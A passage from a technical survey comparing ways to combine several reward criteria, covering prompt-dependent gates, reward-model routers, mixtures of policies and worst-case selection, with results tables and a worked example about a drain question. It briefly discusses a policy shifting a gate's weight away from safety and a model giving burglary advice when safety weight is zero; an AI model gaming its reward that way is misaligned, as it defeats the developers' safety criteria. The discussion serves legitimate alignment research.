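Wang and colleagues compared the gate with a single set of weights trained in the same way on the same corrected scores. They used RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. In the overall figure, the four main categories have a weight of 1 and the older datasets, called prior sets, have a weight of 0.5.

| Category | Fixed weights | Gate |
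|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Prior sets | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 84.9 | 89.0 |

The gate improved the overall score by 4.1 points. Chat Hard accounted for nearly four fifths of the net gain, and ordinary chat got slightly worse. The Bradley–Terry model underlying ArmoRM scored 83.6, so the 19 heads with fixed weights added little to it. These results are good evidence that the heads were more useful with weights that depend on the prompt. They don't show how a policy would behave after training against either version, because the benchmark only involves ranking existing responses.

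Shen and colleagues later found a similar pattern with MiCRo, a smaller gated model, though their baseline was a single reward score instead of fixed weights. Accuracy rose from 69.3 to 75.4 per cent on Chat Hard and from 91.9 to 93.2 on reasoning, but fell from 96.9 to 95.0 on ordinary chat.

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, close to the 89.3 of a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues called RewardBench the only benchmark for reward models then available. Some newer tests, such as the exact-ranking test that Fan's group used in 2026, require more than picking the better of two responses. ArmoRM's RewardBench score doesn't show how it would compare with current reward models on such tests.

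### Learning preference types from ordinary pairs

ArmoRM needed more than 500,000 detailed labels, by Shen's count. MiCRo instead learns its heads from ordinary pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, without named criteria. Each head represents a type of preference that some annotators share.

The theoretical case for weighting the criteria separately for each prompt is a lower bound on the error of a single Bradley–Terry model when annotators belong to K groups with different preferences. If every group has at least a share ρ of the annotators, the model's excess loss is at least 2ρK times the variance of the groups' average preference probabilities. For two equal groups that prefer a response with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.16 and the bound is 0.32. The best single prediction, 0.5, has an actual excess loss of 0.37.

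However, the proof doesn't use the Bradley–Terry form. It applies to any prediction that ignores the annotator's group, so a mixture with no information about the annotator would also predict 0.5 here. The result therefore supports giving the model some context about the user, and only indirectly supports using several heads.

In the first of MiCRo's two training stages, Shen and colleagues train the heads and a small gate on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model. If p_k is the probability that head k gives to the annotator's choice, the first term of the loss is −log Σ w_k p_k. Its gradient on the gate's logit k is −w_k(p_k − p̄)/p̄, where p̄ is the weighted average of the probabilities. This has the same form as ArmoRM's gradient, including the factor w_k, which slows the recovery of a head whose weight has become small. A second term favors even weights, which makes it harder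 for one head to get nearly all the weight.

In the second stage, the heads stay fixed and the gate also reads a description of what the user wants, such as clear and easy-to-follow instructions. About 50 labelled pairs for each kind of preference are enough to adapt it. For each pair, the method computes target weights proportional to

$$w_k\, p_k^{1/\tau}$$

and trains the gate to predict them. This is a version of the Hedge algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight towards whichever predictors have done best.

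The temperature τ makes a great difference. In the drain pair again, with helpfulness and harmlessness as two heads and β = 1, the helpfulness head gives the annotator's choice of B a probability of 0.413, and the harmlessness head gives it 0.622. With τ = 1, the target for harmlessness is 0.143, and its logit gets a push of 0.043, the same as before. Shen and colleagues used τ values of 0.001 and 0.0001. At 0.001, the target is practically 1 and the push is 0.9, about twenty times as large. This largely solves the problem of a neglected head recovering slowly, but one mislabelled pair can also produce a target of nearly 1 for the wrong head.

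Shen and colleagues tested the result on two datasets whose pairs have a separate label for each attribute. HelpSteer2 has five attributes, including correctness and verbosity, and RPR has nine, including clarity and humour. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward score | 76.3 | 65.9 |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0 | 78.4 |
| ArmoRM | 71.1 | 84.0 |
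| MiCRo | 78.3 | 82.2 |

MiCRo beats ArmoRM on HelpSteer2 but scores lower on RPR. The comparison is uneven because ArmoRM is larger and had more detailed labels, while MiCRo trained on examples from both datasets and ArmoRM trained on neither. An 8-billion-parameter version of MiCRo scored 84.4 on RPR, about the same as ArmoRM. The nine attribute scores behind the fixed-weight figure for RPR are identical to those reported for a mixture trained on HelpSteer2, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

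On some attributes, the gate failed to use heads that were already good. One head was correct on 90.3 per cent of the creativity pairs, but the complete model was correct on only 62.9 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent for the single score. Tripling the number of labelled pairs raised the complete model's accuracy to 66.7 per cent. Adding heads can also make the gate harder to train, and Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated.

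The heads are unlabeled, so a developer has to work out what each one measures. One of MiCRo's heads ranked every clarity pair correctly but only a third of the creativity pairs. Another head might reward harmful responses, so Shen and colleagues recommend testing each head on safety data and masking any that gives high scores to the rejected responses.

### Putting the mixture in the policy

The weights can also combine policies, with no separate reward model. Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, extend DPO to a policy made of several experts:

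$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, \pi_k(y \mid x)$$

Mix-DPO weights its experts the same way for every prompt, while MoE-DPO uses a gate to set the weights for each prompt. The experts can be separate language models or separate output layers on a shared one.

This kind of mixture differs from the products of policies in *MPO*. To sample from it, one picks expert k with probability w_k and generates the whole response with that expert. If one expert always answers the drain question with A and the other with B, an equal mixture gives each answer half the time and never gives C.

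The reward for this policy is log Σ w_k exp(r_k), a smooth version of the maximum. It is never lower than the weighted average, and it favours responses on which at least one expert's reward is very high. With equal weights, B still beats A in the drain example by 0.761 to 0.712, but if all the scores are ten times as large, A wins by 8.81 to 8.36. Selection by the minimum has the opposite tendency, so a developer shouldn't expect this reward to protect against a weak criterion.

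Training alternates between assigning pairs to experts and updating the experts. For each pair, the method first computes every expert's responsibility,

$$q_k = \frac{w_k\, p_k}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j}$$

which is the same as MiCRo's target with τ = 1. Each expert then trains on a DPO-style loss in which q_k determines how much the pair counts. Finally, Mix-DPO sets each weight to the average of its responsibilities, while MoE-DPO trains the gate to predict the responsibilities from the prompt.

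Bohne and colleagues tested Mix-DPO on writing film reviews, using GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They labelled preferences with three reward functions, for positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar, and gave the model three output layers, each with an initial weight of one third. They averaged the scores over 10,000 test prompts.

| Model | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
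| Ordinary DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Mixture, weights fixed at one third | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Mixture, learned weights | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| First output layer alone | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Second output layer alone | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Third output layer alone | 0.632 | 0.342 | 0.267 |

The mixture improved sentiment and grammar, but informativeness fell from 0.363 to 0.326, a drop of more than three standard errors. Every output layer used alone scored higher than this on informativeness. A true mixture of whole responses would score between its members, so the experiment probably blended the output layers at each word, which differs from the procedure in the formula. The first output layer alone did at least as well as ordinary DPO on all three criteria.

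Learning the weights added little, with all three scores within 0.01 of those for fixed equal weights. The responsibilities for each type of preference settled at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, which are all close to one third, though Bohne and colleagues take them as a sign of specialization.

When the mixture used three separate models instead of three output layers, it scored 0.664 for sentiment and 0.350 for informativeness. Informativeness was again lower than with ordinary DPO. The mixture's grammar score is 0.465 in the main results but 0.232 in the appendix. The lower figure is more plausible, because the three models score between 0.198 and 0.243 individually.

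Bohne and colleagues trained the gated version on a different task, using equal numbers of film and book reviews. The gate initially distinguished the two correctly only about 65 per cent of the time.

| Model | Film sentiment | Book sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.603 | 0.648 |
| MoE-DPO, frozen gate | 0.638 | 0.709 |
| MoE-DPO, trained gate | 0.639 | 0.734 |

Training the gate helped with books but made no difference for films. Most of the improvement appeared even with the frozen, rather inaccurate gate, so it could come from the extra output layer. A version with two equally weighted output layers would have separated the gate's effect from the extra layer's, but the experiment didn't include one. The experiment also uses only one criterion, sentiment, so it tests whether a gate can distinguish tasks, not whether it can balance competing criteria.

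### Choices in building a gate

Anyone building a gate has to decide what input it takes, how concentrated its weights can be, which labels to train it on, and whether to keep updating it while the policy trains.

A gate that reads only the prompt can't react to a dangerous omission in a response. Letting the gate read the response too makes this possible, but the policy then influences the weights used to score it, and training may favour wording that moves weight away from a criterion on which the response does poorly. Giving the gate a description of the user's wishes instead avoids this problem, as long as the description comes from the user. In deployment, people often don't state their wishes. Shen and colleagues name this as a limit of their tests, which supplied explicit and partly synthetic descriptions.

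Soft weighting gives every criterion some influence. Sparse weighting sets all but a few weights to zero, which saves computation when each expert is a large model. In the extreme case, the gate becomes a router that picks a single reward model. A weight near zero recovers slowly in a soft gate, and a weight of exactly zero doesn't recover at all under the gradient derived above. Bohne and colleagues suggest penalizing uneven weights early in training and encouraging concentration only later, though the results above don't test that schedule.

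Ratings on named criteria cost more than ordinary preference pairs, but they let a developer check each head against people's judgements instead of having to interpret the heads after training. In either case, the gate's labels should include pairs in which a helpful response is unsafe, for every kind of prompt where that could happen. Without them, training will tend to lower the weight on harmlessness for those prompts.

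During policy training, the gate should never be adjusted to increase the policy's reward, because the gradient on logit k would be w_k(r_k − R), which moves weight to whichever criterion already scores highest. For response A in the drain example, the gate would end up with all its weight on helpfulness and a score of 0.95. Freezing the gate prevents this. MoE-DPO can train its gate alongside the policy because the gate's targets come from labelled pairs. However, the policy's responses change during training, so a frozen gate's weights may stop predicting which responses people prefer. Developers can pause training, collect preferences on the new responses and retrain the gate before continuing.

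## Routing each prompt to one reward model or expert

A soft gate needs a score on every criterion it weights. ArmoRM gets its 19 scores with little compute because they come from one language model, but a soft gate over four separate reward models requires loading all four and running each on every response. A router picks one of the four for each prompt and skips the rest.

The router turns the prompt into a vector, uses the vector to estimate how accurately each reward model would score the responses, and picks the model with the highest estimate. Only that model scores the responses. With N reward models of similar size, scoring takes about 1/N as much compute as running all of them, plus the compute for the router.

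Routing also avoids blending reward models that disagree. If a chat reward model scores mathematics poorly, averaging its scores with those of a mathematics reward model adds noise to every label on a mathematics question. Because one model scores all the responses to a prompt, its zero point and unit can't affect their order. Best-of-n and DPO therefore don't need scores to be comparable across models. Reinforcement learning on raw scores still needs this, because a reward model with a wider range of scores would have more influence on the policy.

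However, routing doesn't resolve a conflict between criteria. In the drain example, a router selects A if it picks the helpfulness score and B if it picks the harmlessness score, and it ignores the other score either way.

### Routing by domain

Namgoong and colleagues trained reward models on five preference datasets, treating each as a domain. Their external router is a classifier trained to recognize a prompt's domain. In one version, the router and the reward models are separate networks. In another, they are adapters, small sets of extra weights that share one language model.

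The mixture of reward experts needs no domain labels. Its internal router learns from ordinary preference pairs along with the rest of the reward model, and its choice of two experts includes some random noise during training. The table compares these designs with single reward models. All the routed designs use the smaller base model.

| Design | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per training epoch |
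|---|---|---|---|
| Single large model | 435 | 69.72 | 17,392 |
| Single base model | 185 | 69.48 | not reported |
| Mixture of reward experts | 207 | 69.61 | 5,010 |
| External router, separate models | 1,110 | 70.03 | 7,355 |
| External router, adapters | 197 | 69.75 | 7,067 |

Namgoong's group treats differences below 2 percentage points as statistically similar, and by that standard all five designs are equally accurate. Two of the datasets could hardly have separated them, because every design scored about 50 per cent on one, which is chance level, and over 99 per cent on the other. The group reports no training time for the single base model, so the shorter training times may also come largely from using a smaller model.

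With routing, a developer can add a domain by training a new reward model and the router, without retraining the existing reward models. If the new reward model trains as quickly as the fastest of the five, an epoch takes 235 seconds for that model and 2,426 for the router, compared with 7,355 for the whole system. But domain labels only identify where a prompt came from, not which reward model judges it best.

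### LASER: learning from the training loss

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, choose reward models by trial and error while the policy trains. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which one repeatedly picks from several options and sees the payoff only of the option picked. Their method, LASER, works as follows:

1. The policy turns each prompt in a batch into a vector, and the average of these vectors becomes the context c.
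2. A bandit algorithm called LinUCB uses c to pick one reward model for the whole batch.
3. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the reward model's scores turn them into pairs of chosen and rejected responses.
4. The policy trains on the pairs with DPO. For reasoning tasks, the loss has an extra term that makes the chosen responses more likely.
5. The negative of the training loss, after normalization, becomes the payoff for the reward model that supplied the labels.

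LinUCB picks the reward model k with the highest value of

$$c^\top \hat\theta_k + \alpha \sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}, \qquad \hat\theta_k = A_k^{-1} b_k$$

The first term is the predicted payoff. The second is a bonus for models that LinUCB has rarely tried on similar batches, and α scales it. The matrix A_k starts as the identity. Each use of model k adds cc^⊤ to A_k and the observed payoff times c to the vector b_k. Suppose the context is always the single number 1 and α = 1. After eight uses, A_k is 9 and the bonus is 1/3, so a model with a predicted payoff of 0.5 gets a total of about 0.83. An untried model with a predicted payoff of 0 gets a bonus of 1, so LinUCB tries it next.

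On three reasoning datasets, Llama-3-8B trained with LASER was on average 2.67 percentage points more accurate than with an ensemble of the reward models' scores, and 1.45 points more accurate than with the best single reward model. On open-ended requests, LASER won 72.69 per cent of comparisons with the ensemble but only 56.34 per cent of those with the best single model. A developer might therefore get much of this advantage over the ensemble by using one good reward model throughout, but may not know in advance which one that is. Training with LASER was also about twice as fast as with the ensemble.

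Low DPO loss is a questionable basis for choosing a reward model because it means the policy easily learned to separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones, whether or not the labels were right. For example, a reward model that always prefers the longer response could be very easy to learn from.

### Adding prior knowledge of each reward model's strengths

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* identifies three other weaknesses in LASER. LASER picks one reward model per batch, even if the prompts in the batch need different ones. (Nguyen's group notes that a batch size of 1 would fix this but would require loading reward models more often.) LinUCB often settles on a single model after a few batches. LASER also starts with no information about what each model does well. The paper's alternative, BayesianRouter, first learns each model's strengths from labelled data.

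The offline stage runs four small reward models on 50,402 human-labeled preference pairs and records which models agree with the human label. An encoder turns the prompt and both responses into a vector h, and each reward model n gets a vector E_n. The score h·E_n estimates how reliable model n is on that pair. When one model is right about a pair and another is wrong, a Bradley–Terry loss trains the score to be higher for the one that is right. An auxiliary loss for predicting whether each individual model is right also makes use of the pairs where all four are right or all four are wrong.

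The online stage replaces LinUCB with Thompson sampling. For each reward model, the router keeps a Gaussian distribution over weight vectors, initially centred on E_n. It draws one vector w_n from each distribution and picks the model with the highest h·w_n. A model with little data has a wide distribution, so its h·w_n is sometimes high enough for the router to try it again. The router's reward is again the negative DPO loss.

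The table shows win rates on the first two benchmarks and accuracy on the last two, all in per cent. "Best single model" is the highest score in each column among the four reward models.

| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 61.86 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| Majority vote | 60.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| Random choice | 58.39 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |
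| LASER | 60.50 | 62.40 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Offline stage only | 61.61 | 64.40 | 74.68 | 56.85 |
| Online stage only | 60.99 | 63.20 | 74.37 | 56.64 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

BayesianRouter did best on all four, beating the best single model by 0.36 to 1.40 points. LASER did worse than both the best single model and the majority vote, contrary to what Nguyen's group found with other reward models. LASER's advantage evidently depends on which models it can choose from.

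A separate test measured how often the model chosen by the offline router ranked the right response higher. It used only pairs that at least one of the four models ranked correctly, so a perfect router would score 100 per cent. On data similar to its training data, the router scored 90.31 per cent, compared with 81.43 for the best single model. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark outside its training data, the router scored 87.92 per cent. Using one of the reward models for every pair scored 87.65, a difference of about eight pairs out of 2,939. In four of the five categories, including mathematics and safety, at least one single model scored higher than the router.

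The online stage is meant to help with unfamiliar data, but it added little when the same pairs were replayed as training data. The full system labelled 88.23 per cent of them correctly, against 87.92 per cent without online updates. The paper acknowledges that the payoff may favour reward models that agree with the current policy. It argues that exploration soon moves the policy to responses on which a flawed reward model's loss rises. It also argues that good reward models give more consistent labels, but a reward model that favours longer responses would also give consistent labels.

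Because BayesianRouter chooses a reward model for each pair of responses, it can also produce circular preferences. In the drain example, B beats A if it sends that pair to a harmlessness model, and A beats C and C beats B if it sends the other two pairs to a helpfulness model. Choosing one reward model per prompt rules out such cycles, provided the model scores each response separately.

### Looking up similar questions

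*CTTS* (collective test-time scaling; Song, Tang and colleagues, 2025) selects reward models without training a router. It collects questions from the validation sets of several benchmarks, has ten language models answer them, and marks each answer as correct or incorrect. A reward model's accuracy on a question is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which it scores the correct answer higher.

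For a new question, the method finds the most similar questions in the collection. It multiplies each reward model's accuracy on each of these questions by that question's similarity to the new one, adds up the results and picks the model with the highest total. Suppose the method finds two questions, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6. A mathematics model with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.5 gets 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02, while a coding model with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.9 gets 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08, so the coding model scores the answers.

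Song's "mixture of reward models" can also choose a weighted combination of reward models when such combinations worked on similar questions. The formula for these combinations does not normalize the scores, so differences in their scales again act as hidden weights.

Song and colleagues tested the selection with three language models on programming, mathematics and science questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

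| Reward model | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Nemotron-49B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 67.69 | 69.27 | 64.40 |
| Mathematics model | 67.42 | 69.10 | 64.20 |
| Fixed combination of both | 67.76 | 69.50 | 64.77 |
| Chosen for each question | 69.47 | 70.71 | 66.05 |

The fixed combination barely improved on the coding model, and it did worse than either reward model alone on the 32-billion-parameter model's programming answers. Choosing one reward model per question scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than the fixed combination. Some of this gain could come from having more reward models available, because the selection method chose from eight and the fixed combination used two.

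The complete system, which also combines answers from all ten language models, averaged 78.84 per cent on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.01 for best-of-n. On the three benchmarks in the table, it scored 80.11 with selected reward models and 78.21 with the coding model alone, so reward model selection accounts for only part of its advantage. The stored questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions in all but one case. A developer whose users ask about unfamiliar subjects would have fewer similar stored questions to use.

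### What a misrouted prompt costs

Suppose the drain question should go to a harmlessness model, which selects B. If the router sends it to a helpfulness model by mistake, the user gets A, and the harmlessness score falls from 0.90 to 0.40. If the router makes this mistake on a share ε of such prompts, the expected loss is

$$\varepsilon \times (0.90 - 0.40) = 0.50\,\varepsilon$$

At the 9.69 per cent error rate of BayesianRouter's offline stage on familiar data, the expected loss in safety is 0.048. At its 12.08 per cent error rate on RewardBench 2, the expected loss is 0.060. This loss falls entirely on the roughly one in ten users who get A instead of B, and each of them loses the full 0.50.

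A soft gate can tolerate more error here. If the right weight on helpfulness is 0.2 and the gate returns 0.5, B still scores higher, because A overtakes it only above a weight of about 0.59. Above that weight, the soft gate also selects A and loses as much as the router.

The overall error rate can be misleading if the gap differs between prompts. Suppose two reward models select the same response for 900 of 1,000 prompts and differ as above on the other 100. If the router misroutes 50 prompts and the mistakes are spread evenly, only five change the response, and the average loss is 0.0025. If all 50 fall among the 100 prompts where the models differ, the average loss is 0.025. Developers should therefore measure routing errors on prompts where the reward models disagree, and report the largest losses as well as the average.

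### Evolutionary Soups: gates inside the policy

A gate can also choose among policies that each specialize in one objective. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) trains one adapter per objective on a shared language model. At each layer, a small gate uses the current hidden state to set the weight of each adapter. These weights can be exactly 0 or 1, so the gate can route to a single adapter at one layer and mix several at another.

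Kong and colleagues compare this with two simpler designs, one that uses the same fixed weights for every prompt and one whose gate sets weights for each prompt but applies the same weights at every layer. They state a theorem that per-layer gates can reach combinations of rewards that neither simpler design can reach or improve on. The proof assumes that the hidden state contains enough information to determine the best weights, and that these weights change continuously with the hidden state. It also relies on evidence that the best weights vary between prompts and layers. The theorem covers what a suitable gate could achieve, but training may not find that gate.

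To show that the best weights vary between prompts, Kong's group tried many sets of weights on each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Compared with using the user's stated preferences as the weights, this raised the weighted reward by up to 13.1 per cent on a task balancing helpfulness and safety, and by up to 24.7 per cent on summarization. These figures probably overstate what a gate could gain, because Kong's group picked the weights after seeing the rewards, which a gate can't do. A better set of fixed weights might also have produced some of the gain.

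Gradient training on a weighted sum would tend to miss unsupported compromises like C in the drain example, so Kong and colleagues use an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with random gates, creates new ones by combining and randomly changing them, and scores them all on a fresh sample of prompts. It keeps the gates that together cover the widest range of good compromises. A user's preferences then determine which of the final gates to use.

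The next table shows results for helpfulness and safety with Llama-2-7B, averaged over 11 sets of user preferences. The shortfall is the largest weighted distance from the best attainable score on any objective, so lower is better.

| Design | Weighted reward | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights (rewarded soups) | 0.750 | 0.190 |
| Gate, same weights at every layer | 0.750 | 0.164 |
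| Gate, separate weights at each layer | 0.776 | 0.135 |

Making the gate depend on the prompt reduced the shortfall but didn't raise the average weighted reward, which improved only with per-layer weights. The two gates were much closer with Qwen2-7B, where weighted reward was 0.804 and 0.806 and shortfall was 0.125 and 0.121. Kong and colleagues call per-layer gating decisive, but these figures support that only for Llama.

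The comparison with fixed weights is also uneven. Evolutionary Soups uses the best of its gates for each set of preferences, whereas rewarded soups has to use the preferences themselves as its weights. With preferences of 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, rewarded soups scored 0.555. The safety expert alone scored 0.960 on safety, so it would have scored at least 0.6 × 0.960 = 0.576 overall. Choosing the best rewarded soups mixture for each set of preferences would have narrowed the gap.

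Evolving the gates for three tasks took 350 GPU-hours, in addition to 152 for the experts. Training a separate model for every set of preferences took 944 GPU-hours, but those models earned a higher weighted reward on a task balancing harmlessness, helpfulness and humour (0.746 against 0.732). Unlike a reward model router, the gate doesn't reduce the computation needed to use the experts, because generation still runs all of them. It also can't make the system safer than its experts allow. When the preferences put all the weight on helpfulness, the system with the selected gate produced advice on breaking into a house, while with the balanced gate it refused. Developers who let users set the preferences should therefore limit how far users can lower the weight on safety.

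### Mixing policies instead of rewards

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* argues that a combined reward forces conflicting objectives to compete within each training update, producing a policy that does worse than it could on all of them. Its method, PRISM, combines the positive policy for each reward with the shared negative policy through a weighted sum of their logits, which are the policies' raw scores for every possible next word or word fragment:

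$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^+ - \gamma z^-, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

The developer can change the weights α_k after training, but PRISM uses the same weights for every prompt, so it averages policies rather than routing between them.

In theory, combining the positive policies this way has the same target as training on the weighted rewards, as with the products of policies in *MPO*. Any improvement over that training must come from the negative policy or from easier training. In a test on tool use, removing the negative policy lowered accuracy from 53.46 to 52.84 per cent, and replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one lowered it to 52.56. The objectives can still compete during training, because every positive policy updates the same underlying language model.

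PRISM's largest reported gain is on science questions with a small DeepSeek model, where its overall score was 62.73, compared with 44.96 for *GDPO*. Most of the gain came from following the required answer format. On the harder of the two benchmarks, PRISM followed the format 81.25 per cent of the time, compared with 26.34 per cent for *GDPO*. Its accuracy was 33.04 per cent, compared with 28.35 per cent for *GDPO*.

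For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRISM's reported overall score is 71.34, 8.0 points above the comparison score of 63.30. But PRISM's average on the harder benchmark doesn't match the three figures behind it. Recalculating it like the other averages lowers the overall score to about 65.9 and the lead to 2.6 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PRISM led the best method that combined rewards by only 0.6 points. The gains on helpfulness and safety were also small, from 0.04 to 0.15 points on the average of the two scores. PRISM needs an extra branch of computation for each reward and one for the negative policy, so with three rewards it does about four times as much computation per word as a single policy.

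## Selecting by the weakest criterion

Worst-case selection uses the lowest score, so it can account for a particular response doing badly on one criterion, which a gate or router that reads only the prompt can't do. The rule is incomplete until the developer decides whether to find the lowest score for each response, for each prompt or for the policy as a whole. Papers often leave this choice implicit, although it can change which policy is selected.

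### Where to take the minimum

The response-level minimum finds the lowest score of each response, then averages those scores over all responses and prompts. The prompt-level minimum averages each criterion over the responses to one prompt, picks the lowest average, and then averages over prompts. The population-level minimum averages each criterion over all prompts and responses and picks the lowest at the end. For any policy, the three always fall in the same order:

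$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_y \min_k r_k(x,y)}_{\text{response-level}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x \min_k \mathbb{E}_y\, r_k(x,y)}_{\text{prompt-level}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_k \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_y\, r_k(x,y)}_{\text{population-level}}$$

The first inequality holds because a response's lowest score is no higher than its score on any criterion k. Over the responses to one prompt, the average lowest score is therefore no higher than the average score on k. This is true for every k, including the criterion with the lowest average, and averaging over prompts gives the result. The second inequality follows in the same way, with each prompt's average scores in place of the scores of single responses.

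Suppose a policy answers the drain question with A 35 per cent of the time and with B 65 per cent of the time. Its average helpfulness is 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.7225, and its average harmlessness is 0.725. Both averages are above the 0.65 that C scores on its weaker criterion. But A's lowest score is 0.40 and B's is 0.60, so the policy's response-level minimum averages 0.53, which is below C's 0.65.

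The prompt-level and population-level minimums are the same when there is only one prompt. To separate them, suppose that 35 per cent of drain questions are about kitchen sinks, the rest are about showers, and both kinds have the same three candidate responses.

| Policy | Population-level | Prompt-level | Response-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B at random, 35 to 65 | **0.7225** | **0.7225** | 0.53 |
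| Always A for sinks, always B for showers | **0.7225** | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Always C | 0.65 | 0.65 | **0.65** |

The population-level minimum gives the first two policies the same score, although the second gives the risky answer to everyone with a blocked sink, because safe answers about showers can offset unsafe answers about sinks. Under the prompt-level minimum, answers to different questions can't offset each other, but one user's safe answer can still offset another user's unsafe answer to the same question. Only the response-level minimum scores each answer separately.

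When the minimum is taken over population-level averages, harmlessness can have no effect on which answer is selected. Suppose 99 per cent of prompts are about soup, and the policy scores 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.98 for harmlessness on them. If it answers the remaining 1 per cent, the drain questions, with A, its overall averages are about 0.70 and 0.97. Helpfulness is the lower average, so the rule selects the most helpful drain answer, which is A.

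### The least favourable weights

For fixed scores, the minimum equals a weighted sum under the least favourable weights. Training a policy to raise its population-level minimum is therefore a game in which the policy maximizes the weighted sum and an opponent chooses the weights. With the drift penalty, the objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so the minimax theorem allows the two sides to move in either order:

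$$\max_\pi \min_w \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k r_k\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big\} = \min_w \max_\pi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k r_k\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big\}$$

On the right-hand side, the inner step is ordinary training on a fixed weighted average. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, give a closed form for inner problems of this type. Applied to the weighted sum, it says that the best attainable value is

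$$D(w) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k r_k(x,y)/\beta\Big)$$

and that the policy attaining it is proportional to π_ref · exp(Σ w_k r_k/β). Minimizing D over the weights and then training once on the resulting average gives the population-level optimum. So with a drift penalty, the population-level minimum is a form of averaging, and what distinguishes it is how it finds the weights.

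The slope of D with respect to w_k is the trained policy's average score on criterion k. At the least favourable weights, the policy therefore has the same average score on every criterion with positive weight, and at least that score on any criterion with zero weight.

These weights must all fall on one criterion when the scores are already fixed, as they are for a single response, but they can be split when training changes the scores. In the drain example with a negligible drift penalty, putting all the weight on helpfulness produces A, which scores only 0.40 on harmlessness, while putting it all on harmlessness produces B, which scores only 0.60 on helpfulness. In both cases the opponent would do better by moving weight to the other criterion. The least favourable weights are about 0.59 for helpfulness and 0.41 for harmlessness, which give A and B the same weighted score of 0.72.

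One criterion gets all the weight only if training on that criterion alone still leaves it with the lowest average. The soup example meets this condition because helpfulness stays lower whatever the policy does about drains. A heavy drift penalty can have the same effect. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C a third of the time each, so harmlessness starts at 0.65 and helpfulness at 0.73. If β is above about 0.86, the policy can't move far enough to close the gap, and harmlessness gets all the weight.

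The prompt-level problem has the same solution, except that the opponent chooses new weights for every prompt. Its optimum is what training would produce under an adversarial gate, w(x), that minimizes the best attainable score on each prompt. ArmoRM's gate instead sets its weights to predict annotators' choices, so they need not match the adversarial ones.

A gate that reads only the prompt cannot always do this for the response-level minimum. Under that rule, the model trains on a single reward, min_k r_k(x, y), and the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(min_k r_k/β). The table shows the optimal policies for the drain question when β = 0.05 and the reference model again gives each response a third of the time. The least favourable weights are then 0.55 and 0.45.

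| Training objective | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 16 | 73 | 11 | 0.662 | 0.793 |
| Population- or prompt-level minimum | 31 | 57 | 12 | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| Response-level minimum | 0.5 | 27 | 73 | 0.638 | 0.723 |

The response-level policy has lower average scores on both criteria than the policy trained on an equal average, but it gives the dangerous answer to one user in 200 instead of one in six. A developer who looked only at average scores would conclude that the response-level policy was worse. The population-level policy gives the dangerous answer to almost a third of users, even though it uses a worst-case rule.

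These equivalences assume that the policy can represent any probability distribution. A real network shares its parameters between prompts, and training may stop short of the optimum, so the equivalences hold only approximately.

### Finding the weights before training

Algorithms for such games usually alternate between updating the policy and updating the weights. Huang's group point out that this can be unstable, and that it is expensive to retrain a language model every time the weights change. Because D depends only on the reference model's responses, they find the weights first:

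1. Sample many responses from the reference model and score them on every criterion.
2. Use these scores to estimate D, and minimize it by gradient descent. There is only one variable per criterion.
3. Train the policy once, with the weights fixed.

They developed the method to maximize helpfulness while requiring a given average improvement in safety, and they note that it also applies to the problem in *MaxMin-RLHF*. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and one safety requirement, the scores predicted the safety gains of the trained models well. The safety weight settled once they used about 600 prompts, but it tended to be too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict requirements. The number of responses matters because of the exponential in D. At β = 0.05, a response that scores 0.35 higher counts about 1,100 times as much, so a few rare,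 high-scoring responses can determine the estimate.

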